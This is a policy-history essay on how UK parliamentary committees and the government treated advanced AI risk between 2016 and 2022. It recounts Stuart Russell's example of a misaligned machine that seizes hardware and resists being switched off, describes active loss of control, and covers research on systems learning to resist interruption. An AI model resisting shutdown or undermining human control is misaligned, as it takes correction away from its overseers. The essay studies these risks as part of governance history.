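# How the UK Parliament and government dealt with the risks of advanced AI, 2016 to 2022

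## The risk, the institutions and the starting point in 2016

Advanced AI risk is the danger that AI systems at least as capable as humans will cause severe and widespread harm, including by escaping human control. The British government received warnings about it well before 2023, when it made AI safety a national policy. One of them, Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), appeared in the evidence volume of the annual report of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the official who leads science advice to ministers. Beckstead and Ord argued that nobody could rule out a catastrophe from long-term developments in AI, and asked the government to include the subject in its scanning for future threats. Between 2016 and 2022, committees of both Houses of Parliament, new government bodies and two national strategies also touched on the danger.

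Few people in government worked on the risks of advanced AI. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair a new taskforce on the most capable AI models, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of such models, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join in April. The count covers only technical researchers in one department, which was a few months old, and leaves out policy staff and anyone in defence or intelligence. Hogarth also had reason to stress how little he had inherited. Still, the department in charge of AI had almost nobody who could test claims about advanced systems first-hand.

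In 2023 the government set up the taskforce and hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November, where it launched the AI Safety Institute. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute had more than 30 technical researchers within a year of Hogarth's arrival.

### Terms

AI in 2016 was narrow, so a program that played chess could not also trade shares. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Price's written evidence to a Commons committee in April 2016, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all fields. Both terms describe a machine's abilities and do not imply that it is conscious or malicious.

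People worried about machines taking control long before today's terms for that risk existed. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, reminded the committee that Alan Turing had written in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. In the 1960s I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, tried to estimate the value of an ultra-intelligent machine. He took an estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the economy, £100 billion, and multiplied it by a million. He added that he could not say whether the figure would be positive or negative, so the machine might cause a huge loss.

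Misalignment is the usual explanation of how advanced AI could do more harm than good. A misaligned AI pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended, and it can do so while following its instructions exactly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of the standard textbook on AI, gave an example that the Future of Life Institute published in *Policy Exchange* (2015). Suppose that someone asks a superintelligent machine for as many digits of pi as possible. The request has no upper limit, so the machine can always do better by acquiring more computing hardware. It also does better if nobody can switch it off, because it calculates nothing when it is off. Taken to its end, this would turn the whole Earth into a supercomputer and leave nobody alive, even though the machine had done what it was asked. Russell argued that people do not know how to write human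 values reliably into a program, and that a superintelligent system with the wrong goal could be very hard to stop.

In a briefing for peers ahead of a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library distinguished passive from active loss of control over AI. In the passive case, people stop supervising a system because it works too fast or too opaquely for them, because they trust it too much, or because competitors have already automated the same work. In the active case, the system itself undermines human control, either because someone built it to do so or because it is misaligned.

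Existential risk is narrower than advanced AI risk. Beckstead and Ord define it as a risk of humanity's premature extinction, or of permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. An AI system that cut off a country's power supply for a month would do severe harm but fall far short of this definition. British policy uses the broader term "extreme risk" for rare events with very severe national or global effects. A minister can therefore accept that AI poses an extreme risk and still doubt that it could cause human extinction.

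### How a concern becomes policy

A concern from outside government often reaches ministers through a select committee, a group of MPs or peers that takes evidence and publishes a report. In the Commons, a committee of up to 11 members shadows each government department and sits for the whole parliament. The Lords also appoint special inquiry committees, which study one current issue and finish within a year, as UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains. An all-party parliamentary group (APPG), by contrast, is an informal group of MPs and peers with a shared interest and has no official powers.

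An inquiry usually opens with terms of reference and a public call for written evidence. The committee then invites some of those who wrote in, along with ministers and officials, to answer questions in person. Giving evidence puts a claim on the public record under somebody's name, where the committee can take it up, though nobody is obliged to act on it. The Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), the rulebook for civil servants, requires them to speak for their ministers and to avoid personal views on policy. An official who privately feared advanced AI could not have told a committee so on their own account, so the absence of such fears from a transcript is poor evidence of what officials thought.

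Committees can send for people and papers, but they cannot compel a minister to attend. Only the House as a whole can punish a refusal. In practice, committees depend on good will and the embarrassment a refusal causes, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*. Chairs try to get every member to endorse the final report because a unanimous report is more likely to win cross-party support. The government must reply to the report but need not accept any of it.

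Departments aim to reply within two months. Cabinet Office rules allow longer for complex or technical reports, though a delay of more than six months should be exceptional. Ministers reply to matters of substance with a command paper, which they formally present to Parliament, and to lesser recommendations with a letter or memorandum. A command paper that contains new policy will probably need the collective agreement of ministers, so a new promise in one has backing beyond a single department. This requirement also gives departments a reason to restate what they already do, because that is quicker to clear.

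Government replies can also be late and thin. *How not to respond to a committee report* (Norton, 2015) describes the reply to a December 2014 report by the Lords Constitution Committee on the office of Lord Chancellor. The government took more than two months to produce a letter, and when peers debated the report the following July, every backbench speaker found the reply inadequate. Such a debate makes a minister defend the government's position in public but does little more. A general election, such as those in 2017 and 2019, can do more damage than a poor reply. Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves, so their inquiries stop and new committees must decide whether to pick them up.

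The government writes its own strategy papers, so ministers choose what goes into them. A strategy paper is not law, no court will enforce it, and a later government can drop it. Its practical force depends on whether its promises come with a department to carry them out and a budget. Parliament can hold officials to account for both. Each department's accounting officer answers to the Public Accounts Committee for its spending, and the senior responsible owner of each major government project must explain its delivery to select committees. If a paper expresses concern about AGI but sets up no project and commits no money, Parliament can only question a minister about it.

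Four questions help to separate a document that mentions advanced AI risk from one that changes what the government does.

1. Does it name the risk? General remarks about ethics or public trust do not count, and neither do warnings about bias or lost jobs.
2. Does it assess the risk? An assessment gives a likelihood, a timescale or a scale of harm, or at least an argument for thinking the danger large or small.
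3. Does it make someone responsible, so that a particular minister, official or body has to account for the matter later?
4. Does it pay for work on this danger, as distinct from AI in general?

Giving an official responsibility for a risk and funding the work are harder than naming and assessing the risk. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord later told Parliament that, besides better foresight tools, Britain needed incentives for decision makers to act on what the tools found and more government expertise in fields such as AI. He proposed eight Risk Ownership Units inside departments, each with two to six civil servants. The chapter he had written with Nick Beckstead in 2014 illustrates the difficulty, because it names the risk and assesses it over several pages but gives no official a task and comes with no money. The volume also carries a notice that its contents do not represent the policy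 of any government.

### Britain at the start of 2016

DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI companies, was in London, and Google had owned it since 2014. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go by five games to nil. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to win by searching them all. AlphaGo had learned much of its play from records of human games and from games against itself. Many specialists had thought such a win was about ten years away. AlphaGo could only play Go, so its wins were weak evidence about AGI, but they showed that experts could overestimate how long advances in AI would take.

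Britain also had an unusual share of the people who studied the risks of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. At Cambridge, Price had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the astronomer Martin Rees, a member of the House of Lords. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in October 2016. It was a partnership of Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, with a ten-year grant of £10 million (Armstrong 2017, in *AI*).

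In January 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The meeting led to an open letter in favour of "robust and beneficial" AI, which leading researchers in many countries signed. The letter gave the subject a respectability it had lacked. The meeting also led to a private donation of $10 million from Elon Musk for AI safety research, according to the centre.

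Specialists disagreed about how serious the danger was, and Beckstead and Ord had reported that disagreement to the government. They described a 2012 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The median respondent also gave an 8% chance that the consequences for humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Only 29 of the 100 had replied, and Beckstead and Ord warned against taking the figures at face value, because people who build AI systems have no special skill in forecasting their effects on society.

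By contrast, a panel convened in 2009 by the main American association of AI researchers doubted that humans would lose control of intelligent systems on any large scale and wanted to reassure the public. Beckstead and Ord objected that the panel had given no reasons for its confidence and had heard from none of the people who were worried. They concluded only that experts disagreed about whether there was a real chance of disaster, and that the government should therefore look into it.

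They also explained why a government might neglect the problem even if it believed the problem was real. Every country benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, whoever pays, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. The costs of regulation fall on regulators and a few industries, while the benefits are spread thinly and hard to see. Many of the beneficiaries are not yet born. The authors asked the government to include AI in its existing horizon scanning, its regular search for future threats and opportunities, rather than create a new institution. The Government Office for Science, which supports the Chief Scientific Adviser, ran that work with the Cabinet Office as a single team.

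By then researchers were also taking the subject to policymakers in person. In March 2015 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, spoke to senior policy professionals at a meeting in a Cambridge fellowship programme. Rex (2015) summarised the talk in *The opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence*. Ó hÉigeartaigh used the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden plunge in American share prices, to show how hard it is to design algorithms that always perform as expected, and called for research on transparent and predictable systems. He argued that even a low probability of the worst outcomes deserved some thought, given the size of the harm. But he also thought it foolish to plan regulation for very strong AI while it remained hypothetical, and feared that holding a public debate too early could do damage.

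The Cambridge centre then held an event with Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in Westminster. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, dates it to 1 September 2015. The exact day is a little uncertain, because the write-up of the event was published on that date and places it only in the same week. Price, Russell and Bostrom spoke, as did Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher on automation. Policy Exchange treated the evening as part of its research on welfare and the workplace. The write-up opened with Osborne's suggestion that automation could make a third of British jobs obsolete, and then turned to superintelligence.

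Russell told the audience not to panic. He said AGI was several conceptual breakthroughs away and highly unlikely within five to ten years, though breakthroughs are hard to predict. Lord Rutherford, for example, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. In their version for Policy Exchange's own site, Osborne and Russell proposed much more technical research, begun early, as the remedy, and the think tank promised to return to AI regularly in the coming months. In 2015, Russell and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted attention and support for research from the government, which could have supplied both at little cost. Neither had asked ministers to regulate advanced AI.

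## The Commons science committee inquiry of 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had been running "evidence checks", in which it asked government departments for a short statement of the evidence behind a policy. The government was unable to write one for AI. In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the committee gave this as its reason for opening an inquiry into the subject, and added that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to influence them.

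The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee issued its call for evidence in March 2016. The call covered four subjects: jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. Anyone who wanted to raise the risks of advanced AI had to do so under the last. The committee's web page for the inquiry, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, gives only industrial policy as background, namely that the government had named robotics one of its "Eight Great Technologies" and had promised a Leadership Council for the sector.

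The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses in two sessions, on 24 May and 28 June. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford was the only witness who worked on the long-term effects of AI. The others came from robotics, computing, education research, consultancy, public funding bodies and a group that campaigns on weapons. No minister or departmental official appeared, but the business department sent two written submissions on the government's behalf.

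### What the witnesses thought of general AI

In her opening question, Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative chair, quoted Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", contrasted it with the view that general AI was still decades away, and asked what was realistic. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who spoke for a Royal Society working group on machine learning, replied that narrow AI was already in people's phones, but that general AI, the witnesses' usual term for AGI, was "an extremely long way away" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016).

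Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, apologised before asking what he called the "Terminator" question. He wanted to know whether AI could get out of control, even in the medium term, like the weapons system in the film that becomes self-aware and turns on the people who built it. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, did not want to rule out great changes over a very long period, but he thought science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Jennings said the problem would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime. When Stringer pointed out that the panel had not ruled it out, Philip Nelson, chair of Research Councils UK, replied that good regulation would prevent such scenarios.

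The film made the danger easier to dismiss. A machine does not have to be self-aware to be misaligned in the way Stuart Russell had described the year before. Nobody on the panel discussed this kind of misalignment when answering Stringer.

Jim Dowd, also Labour, had come closer to it a few minutes earlier. He asked how anyone could ensure that a system which learns and adapts is learning what its makers intended. Jennings said that engineers can prove some things about ordinary software, such as that it will never take a particular action, if they are willing to pay for the tools. He said that nobody really knew how to do this in general for systems that adapt, and that the problem needed basic research. Nelson agreed that the problem was fundamental. These answers fit poorly with his later confidence in regulation, because a regulator cannot enforce a standard that nobody knows how to check.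 The panel's better reason for calm was that powerful systems were a long way off.

Only Cotton-Barratt gave the committee figures on timing. He said that in several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He conceded that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought their judgement deserved weight because they knew the technology better than outsiders. A date between 2040 and 2050 was within the likely lifetime of most people in the room, so the surveys contradicted Jennings, who had offered only his own assertion. The surveys were weak evidence, for the reason Beckstead and Ord had given in 2014. But even a chance several times lower than 10% was a reason for the government to look into the matter.

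Cotton-Barratt told MPs that it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions about AI and that legislators should not attempt any. He did not ask them to regulate general AI, but advised them on the rules they would be making anyway for technologies such as driverless cars and medical software. He said those rules should "remain robust to possibly quite radical improvements in capabilities", because arrangements tend to stick once in place. He suggested, for instance, that machines might make small decisions alone but should consult a human before important ones. He also thought it might be natural to draw a line at letting machines decide to kill, even if allowing it looked beneficial in the short term.

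Blackwood asked him whether it was too early to work on ways of verifying what a learning system would do, or whether too few people were doing it. He replied that the problem was mostly too few people. He said it would be too early for most technologies, because research gets easier once there is something built to study, but AI's effects could be so extreme that it was worth designing ahead.

Chris Green, a Conservative, then asked how to align a system's values with human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt said that many of the people concerned about the long term were working on this and were still drawing up research agendas. He said reasonable people disagreed about whether making machines act in human interests would be easy or hard. He urged the government not to assume that it would be easy, and to support academic research or carry out its own studies.

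The second session produced no more alarm about general AI than the first. Michael Osborne, the Oxford researcher who had written with Russell for Policy Exchange in 2015, called it "a very distant prospect", as recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 28 June. He argued that recent progress owed less to fundamental advances in algorithms than to large datasets and narrowly defined tasks. (Osborne gave MPs a much graver account of advanced AI in 2023.)

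Osborne was more concerned about verification. Tania Mathias, a Conservative, asked how anyone could check that a system which plans and learns was still working as intended, and called this the Hollywood question. Osborne told her it was a critical question for his field. He said researchers had pursued slightly better performance on well-defined problems and had treated interpreting their algorithms as secondary. He criticised deep learning, the technique behind many of the recent successes, because he thought it was harder to verify than some other techniques.

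Mathias also asked whether it was possible to build an intelligence aligned with human values. Osborne said the difficulty lay in understanding what human values are. Machine learning had advanced on tasks with a clear right and wrong answer, but he found it much harder to imagine an algorithm that could understand everything a person wants to achieve. Russell's worry about writing human values into a program rests on the same difficulty. Mathias responded with a joke about "Tibetan AI", and Blackwood then closed the panel.

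Dave Coplin of Microsoft gave the committee a real example of a learning system going wrong. Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, as a research experiment. In the 16 hours it lasted, members of the public taught it to say things the company deeply regretted. Dowd asked how none of Microsoft's clever staff had foreseen this. Coplin said that the designers had been too naive and too absorbed in the technology, and that a research project did not go through the same checks as a product. Tay could do little damage, but one of the world's largest software companies had released a learning system to the public without foreseeing what it would learn.

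### What the specialists asked for

Huw Price had submitted his proposal in April, before the hearings. He thought no single intervention could settle the matter, because the path to AGI was of unknown length and might depend on conceptual advances not yet made. But every step would be valuable for commerce and security, so companies and states would keep taking them. Price therefore recommended a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to keep technologists, academics and policymakers working together, and to monitor and advise on the long-term future of AI. He wanted it to have an explicit long-term remit from the beginning, to lessen the risk that short-term concerns would always displace long-term ones.

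The Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford-linked policy group, made a joint submission. They suggested that Britain could best use its expertise through a "Warnock-style" commission. Baroness Warnock, a philosopher, had led an inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Jennings also praised her inquiry at the May hearing, because it had led to a permanent authority for fertility treatment. He contrasted it with genetically modified plants, where the effort to engage the public had come too late.

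An inquiry like Warnock's reports and then disbands. That suits a technology whose main ethical choices are already visible, as those of IVF were by 1982. Price wanted a body that would still be monitoring AI when the hardest problems arrived, perhaps decades later. The innovation foundation Nesta also favoured a lasting institution. It had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which the government had disbanded. Nesta's chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, complained that it was nobody's job to work out what needed doing.

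Matt Warman, a Conservative, pointed out that the government was about to set up a council on the ethics of data science and asked whether AI needed one too. Cotton-Barratt, whose institute had signed the joint submission, answered that the two fields used many of the same algorithms, so data ethics was probably the right foundation for now. He added that the question might need another look in a few years if AI became more sophisticated. His answer gave the committee less reason to insist on a separate institution for the long term.

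### The visit to DeepMind

On 6 June, between the two hearings, Blackwood, Warman and Victoria Borwick visited DeepMind at King's Cross and met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. They discussed chess computers, a program that had taught itself to play Atari games, AlphaGo, ethics, safety and the company's work with hospitals. The committee published a summary of the visit as an annex to its report.

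The one-sentence entry on safety described it as incredibly important and called for responsible measures, such as "safe exploration", to keep AI within defined constraints. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without trying anything disastrous. Under ethics, DeepMind said it was talking to other AI companies about standards and best practice.

DeepMind's founders had set up the company to build general AI. The annex does not mention that aim, when they expected to achieve it or what they thought could go wrong. It is only a summary, and the MPs may well have asked about these things. But this was the MPs' best opportunity to question people who were trying to build general AI, and they published more about a kidney injury app that, by their own account, did not use AI.

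### What the committee published

Blackwood left the chair in July, and Mathias took over as interim chair. Five members met on 13 September to agree the text. Stringer and Dowd, who had asked most directly about loss of control, were not among them. The report came out on 12 October.

One of the report's 99 paragraphs deals with general AI. The committee explained that translation software does not understand language as people do, that such understanding would require general AI, and that nobody had yet developed it. People disagreed about whether it was possible and when it might arrive. The paragraph ends with a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever".

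This does not explain why Hawking was worried. The committee did not describe misalignment, and it left out the survey figures that Cotton-Barratt had given in answer to the chair's question. It cited Price once, in a footnote, to support the statement that general AI did not yet exist.

The committee made more use of Cotton-Barratt, but on other subjects. It quoted him on transparency, the privacy of patients' data, Britain's lead in research and the difficulty of explaining AlphaGo's moves. It quoted the Global Priorities Project on employment during the Industrial Revolution. The committee therefore cited the specialists in long-term risk mainly on near-term questions.

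The committee addressed worries about control in a section headed "Safety and Control". It wanted methods to verify that AI was operating as intended and would not behave in unwanted ways, whether by accident or through malice. It had good evidence that no such methods existed for systems that keep learning after release. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, saw "no clear paths" to such methods, and David Lane of Heriot-Watt University thought that traditional ways of checking software could not be extended to these systems. The committee then reported Osborne's view that researchers were making progress, and gave two examples from June 2016.

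One was work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on what the press called a "kill switch". A system that learns from rewards may learn to prevent interruptions if they reduce its reward. The researchers looked for a design that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without teaching it to resist. Russell's pi-calculating machine poses the same problem in an extreme form. The other was the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley considered how to engineer AI systems that operate safely and reliably.

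Both pieces of work are directly relevant to advanced AI risk, and the committee did well to notice them within months. But it presented them as signs that the problem was being dealt with. Cotton-Barratt had told the MPs that too few people were working on verification, and Jennings had asked for basic research. The committee made no recommendation about either.

The committee concluded that it was "too soon" for rules covering the whole sector, but that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions should begin at once. The trade body techUK had warned that over-regulation could stifle innovation. Cotton-Barratt, the person most concerned about the long-term questions, had also advised against trying to settle them in law. But the committee dropped his other advice, which was to make near-term rules that would still work after large gains in AI capability. An obvious place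 to apply it was the government's consultation that summer on insurance and liability for self-driving cars, the kind of arrangement he had warned would be hard to change later.

On the day of publication, Mathias said that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*, and that existing machines had narrow roles such as recognising voices or playing Go. UKTN (2016), a technology news site, also quoted her as saying that science fiction was slowly becoming science fact.

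### From Price's body to the proposed Commission

The committee's main proposal on governance was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission resembled the body Price wanted in some respects, but not in the ones that mattered most to him.

| | Price's standing body | The Commission proposed by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser | At the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science |
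| Subject | The long-term future of AI | The social, ethical and legal implications of recent and potential developments in AI |
| Tasks | Monitor the field, advise, and keep researchers and policymakers working together | Establish principles for AI, advise the government on any regulation needed, and foster public dialogue |
| People involved | Technologists, academic groups and policymakers | Scientists, engineers, lawyers, philosophers, industry, NGOs and the public |

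The Commission would have been permanent, as Price wanted. The committee also asked it to advise on any regulation of AI needed to set "limits to its progression". Read broadly, this would have allowed the Commission to recommend that developers not build certain systems. The words "potential developments" could likewise have covered AGI.

But nothing obliged the Commission to consider AGI, and it would have had plenty of other work. The committee had said that verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety needed continuous attention, and it expected the Commission to coordinate closely with the new Council of Data Ethics. All of these issues were already arising in practice. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and newspapers were asking how much NHS data DeepMind could see. With such cases to examine, the Commission could easily have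 put off AGI from year to year, which Price had wanted an explicit remit to prevent.

Moving the body to the Turing Institute also took it out of government, so the commission would have advised from outside. A group under the Chief Scientific Adviser would have had a route into departments and someone in Whitehall to answer for its work.

The committee did not explain either choice, though there were respectable reasons for both. A broad membership outside government might win more public trust, and the evidence of harm from bias was much firmer than the evidence on AGI. Price also expected the Turing Institute to play an important role. Still, the committee could have kept his main point with almost no extra effort by requiring the Commission to report regularly on long-term risks alongside its other work.

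### The government's response

The business department had shown little interest in taking responsibility for the subject. Its first submission listed bodies discussing the wider effects of robotics, including the national academies and the Turing Institute, but not the government. When the committee asked what the government's role was, the department accepted that it had one in "managing and mitigating any risks that might arise". It promised to keep working with the academies, the Government Office for Science and others on ethics and governance.

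The government's failure to set up a robotics Leadership Council suggested that such promises were unreliable. Greg Clark, then the science minister, had agreed to set it up in March 2015, but Buckingham told the MPs that "it did not happen" because of a change of government and a slight change of direction. The department explained that "things have moved on". Ministers had dropped a council meant to promote one of their chosen technologies, so they were unlikely to give much priority to a commission to examine the drawbacks of AI.

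On 21 October, nine days after the report came out, the Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed Commission, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. In November the Government Office for Science published a paper on what AI would mean for decision making. Its subject was narrower than the long-term future of AI, which Price had wanted a body under the Chief Scientific Adviser to watch. The government responded to the committee on 16 January 2017, about a month later than the usual target.

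The Royal Society (2017) commented the next day. Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired a project on data governance for the Society and the British Academy, welcomed what they took as a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise to establish the best principles and the soundest regulation for AI and machine learning. No standing Commission on AI was set up at the Turing Institute, although the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation later took up part of the idea.

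The experts who were ready to help were also looking at other problems, so a government that relied on their projects would hear a lot about data and very little about AGI. Leyser and Richardson said the inherent risk lay in technologies that analyse huge amounts of potentially sensitive data. Peter Donnelly, who chaired the Royal Society's project on machine learning, said it looked five to ten years ahead. The experts in Cotton-Barratt's surveys thought human-level AI would probably take longer than that.

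The committee had three and a half months to press the government further. According to UK Parliament, the inquiry ended on 3 May 2017, the day Parliament dissolved for the general election.

The committee's report passes only the first of the four questions that separate a mention of advanced AI risk from a change in policy, and only barely. It named the danger by quoting Hawking but did not assess it, even though the MPs had heard dates, a probability and an argument about how hard alignment might be. That evidence remains in the public transcripts, where later inquiries could find it.

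Nobody in government became responsible for the risk. The business department told the committee that it had appointed a lead official for robotics, but it presented the post as support for the sector's development. The inquiry also led to no funding for work on the risk. The main engineering research council provided £33.8 million in public funding for robotics research, and Nelson thought that a new national network of robotics centres would cost hundreds of millions. The committee wanted a strategy, with financial support from the government, that included a national robotics institute. It proposed no budget for the Commission and requested no money for research into verifying systems that learn.

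## The House of Lords AI committee, 2017 to 2021

Parliament's next inquiry into AI was much larger. On 29 June 2017, eight weeks after the general election cut short the Commons inquiry, peers appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in the field. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. The other 12 members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam and the science writer Viscount Ridley.

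The committee received 223 written submissions, more than three times as many as the MPs had, and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December. Two ministers, Matt Hancock and Lord Henley, gave evidence, whereas none had appeared before the MPs in 2016. The peers also had a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre and a lesson in programming a neural network, the kind of layered system behind most of the recent progress in AI. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018, with 74 conclusions and recommendations.

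One of the committee's five guiding questions was what risks AI might pose and how to avoid them. People worried about AGI therefore had a clearer opportunity to raise their concerns than in 2016, when the MPs had asked only about social, legal and ethical issues.

### What the peers heard about AGI

The researchers most concerned about advanced AI did submit evidence to the committee. Simon Beard prepared the submission from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, with help from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield and others. One of its three sections dealt with the potential for future advances in AI to cause a catastrophe. Beard offered that section mainly as an answer to the committee's question about ethics. The other two covered who would gain from AI and how governments might reduce the risks, with the caution that governments could also make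 the risks worse.

Like the MPs, the peers cited the specialists in long-term risk mostly on nearer problems. They cited the Future of Humanity Institute on "spear phishing", in which a fraudster tailors an email to one victim. The institute pointed out that AI could automate this, which normally takes a lot of human labour. They also cited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on political messages that algorithms could tailor to huge numbers of voters.

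Eight members visited DeepMind on 13 September 2017 and met Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The peers' note of the visit gave the company's central aim, which was to develop the world's first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task. The MPs' note of their own visit the year before had not mentioned this aim. The peers watched a DeepMind program play the arcade game Breakout, which it had learned over hundreds of games. They also recorded that AI was in its infancy and that "no one could fully comprehend the capabilities" of the systems people might create. DeepMind was worried that premature regulation would hinder research.

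DeepMind, a leading AI company, had told the peers that it was trying to build general AI and that nobody knew what such systems would be able to do. The peers' note mentions an ethics unit, an industry forum on best practice and the difficulty of seeing how AI systems work internally. The note, which is only a summary, records no discussion of how DeepMind would keep a general-purpose machine under control.

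Six members went to Cambridge on 16 November. At the Leverhulme Centre, Huw Price, who had asked MPs for a standing body with a long-term remit, said it was difficult to cover short-term and long-term issues together. Sarah Dillon, who studied stories about AI, came closest to explaining misalignment. She thought the real issues were incompetent machines and machines whose values did not match society's closely enough, rather than malevolent ones. She added that a society's values are often unclear, and so hard to build into anything.

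Dillon's colleague Kanta Dihal talked about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are meant to keep his fictional robots obedient and harmless. People have treated the laws as a model for real robots, but Asimov usually wrote about how the laws went wrong. Stuart Russell had made much the same argument with his example of a pi-calculating machine.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Martina Kunz then spoke for the existential risk centre, in the peers' only recorded meeting with researchers from such a centre. They discussed "bad actors", such as hackers who could use AI to personalise attacks on a much greater scale. They also discussed the danger of an arms race or a new Cold War over AI, and were not optimistic about international restrictions. By the committee's account, they did not discuss AI escaping human control. The host may have chosen the subject, because the talk presented one of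 the Leverhulme Centre's projects. The choice may also have been tactical, since Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared in 2015 that a premature public debate could do damage.

### Why the committee set AGI aside

In the summary of its report, the committee judged that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The peers had discussed superintelligent machines, but believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They gave reasons for this view in several parts of the report, whereas the MPs of 2016 had quoted Stephen Hawking's warning and offered no view of their own.

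The House of Lords committee decided at the start to use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise. All the recent progress had been in narrow systems, which would probably affect people most, whereas there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. For this it cited Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford.

Wooldridge was well placed to judge, and in 2018 no machine came near the committee's definition of AGI, which required all the intellectual capacities of a human being. But it was much harder to estimate how far away AGI was. Marta Halina and two colleagues in Cambridge had told the committee that nobody had a good way to measure the various forms of intelligence, or benchmarks for assessing the progress of projects such as AlphaGo. If they were right, nobody could be very confident that progress towards AGI was close to nil.

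The committee was also cautious because of the field's history. In the 1960s some experts had said they would solve machine intelligence "within a generation". In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, reviewing the field for the Science Research Council, doubted that anyone would build general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, or perhaps ever. Enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s. In an appendix on past government policy, the committee called Lighthill's assessments "arguably prescient". It expected commercial use to keep investment going this time, but thought the excitement was unlikely to last indefinitely.

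These episodes are a good reason to distrust confident dates for AGI, but a weaker reason to think AGI is far off, because specialists have also underestimated progress, as many did with Go. In its footnotes, the committee also cited work by Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. He argued that later accounts had exaggerated the hype of the 1960s and that many computer scientists had made far more moderate predictions, and the committee found this convincing.

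Many AI researchers also told the committee that Hollywood and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly negative view of AI. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, and John Naughton, an academic who writes about technology, were among those who thought that attention to remote threats such as superintelligence distracted people from more immediate problems. Witnesses feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

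Some of these witnesses had an interest in keeping people calm about AI, since a backlash would have made their own work harder. The committee understood this. It heard from Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič that scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win grants, and it refused to ask the government to promote an entirely positive view of AI. But it offered little evidence that superintelligence was crowding out other subjects in government. In Parliament the opposite was closer to the truth, because the MPs had given general AI one paragraph out of 99.

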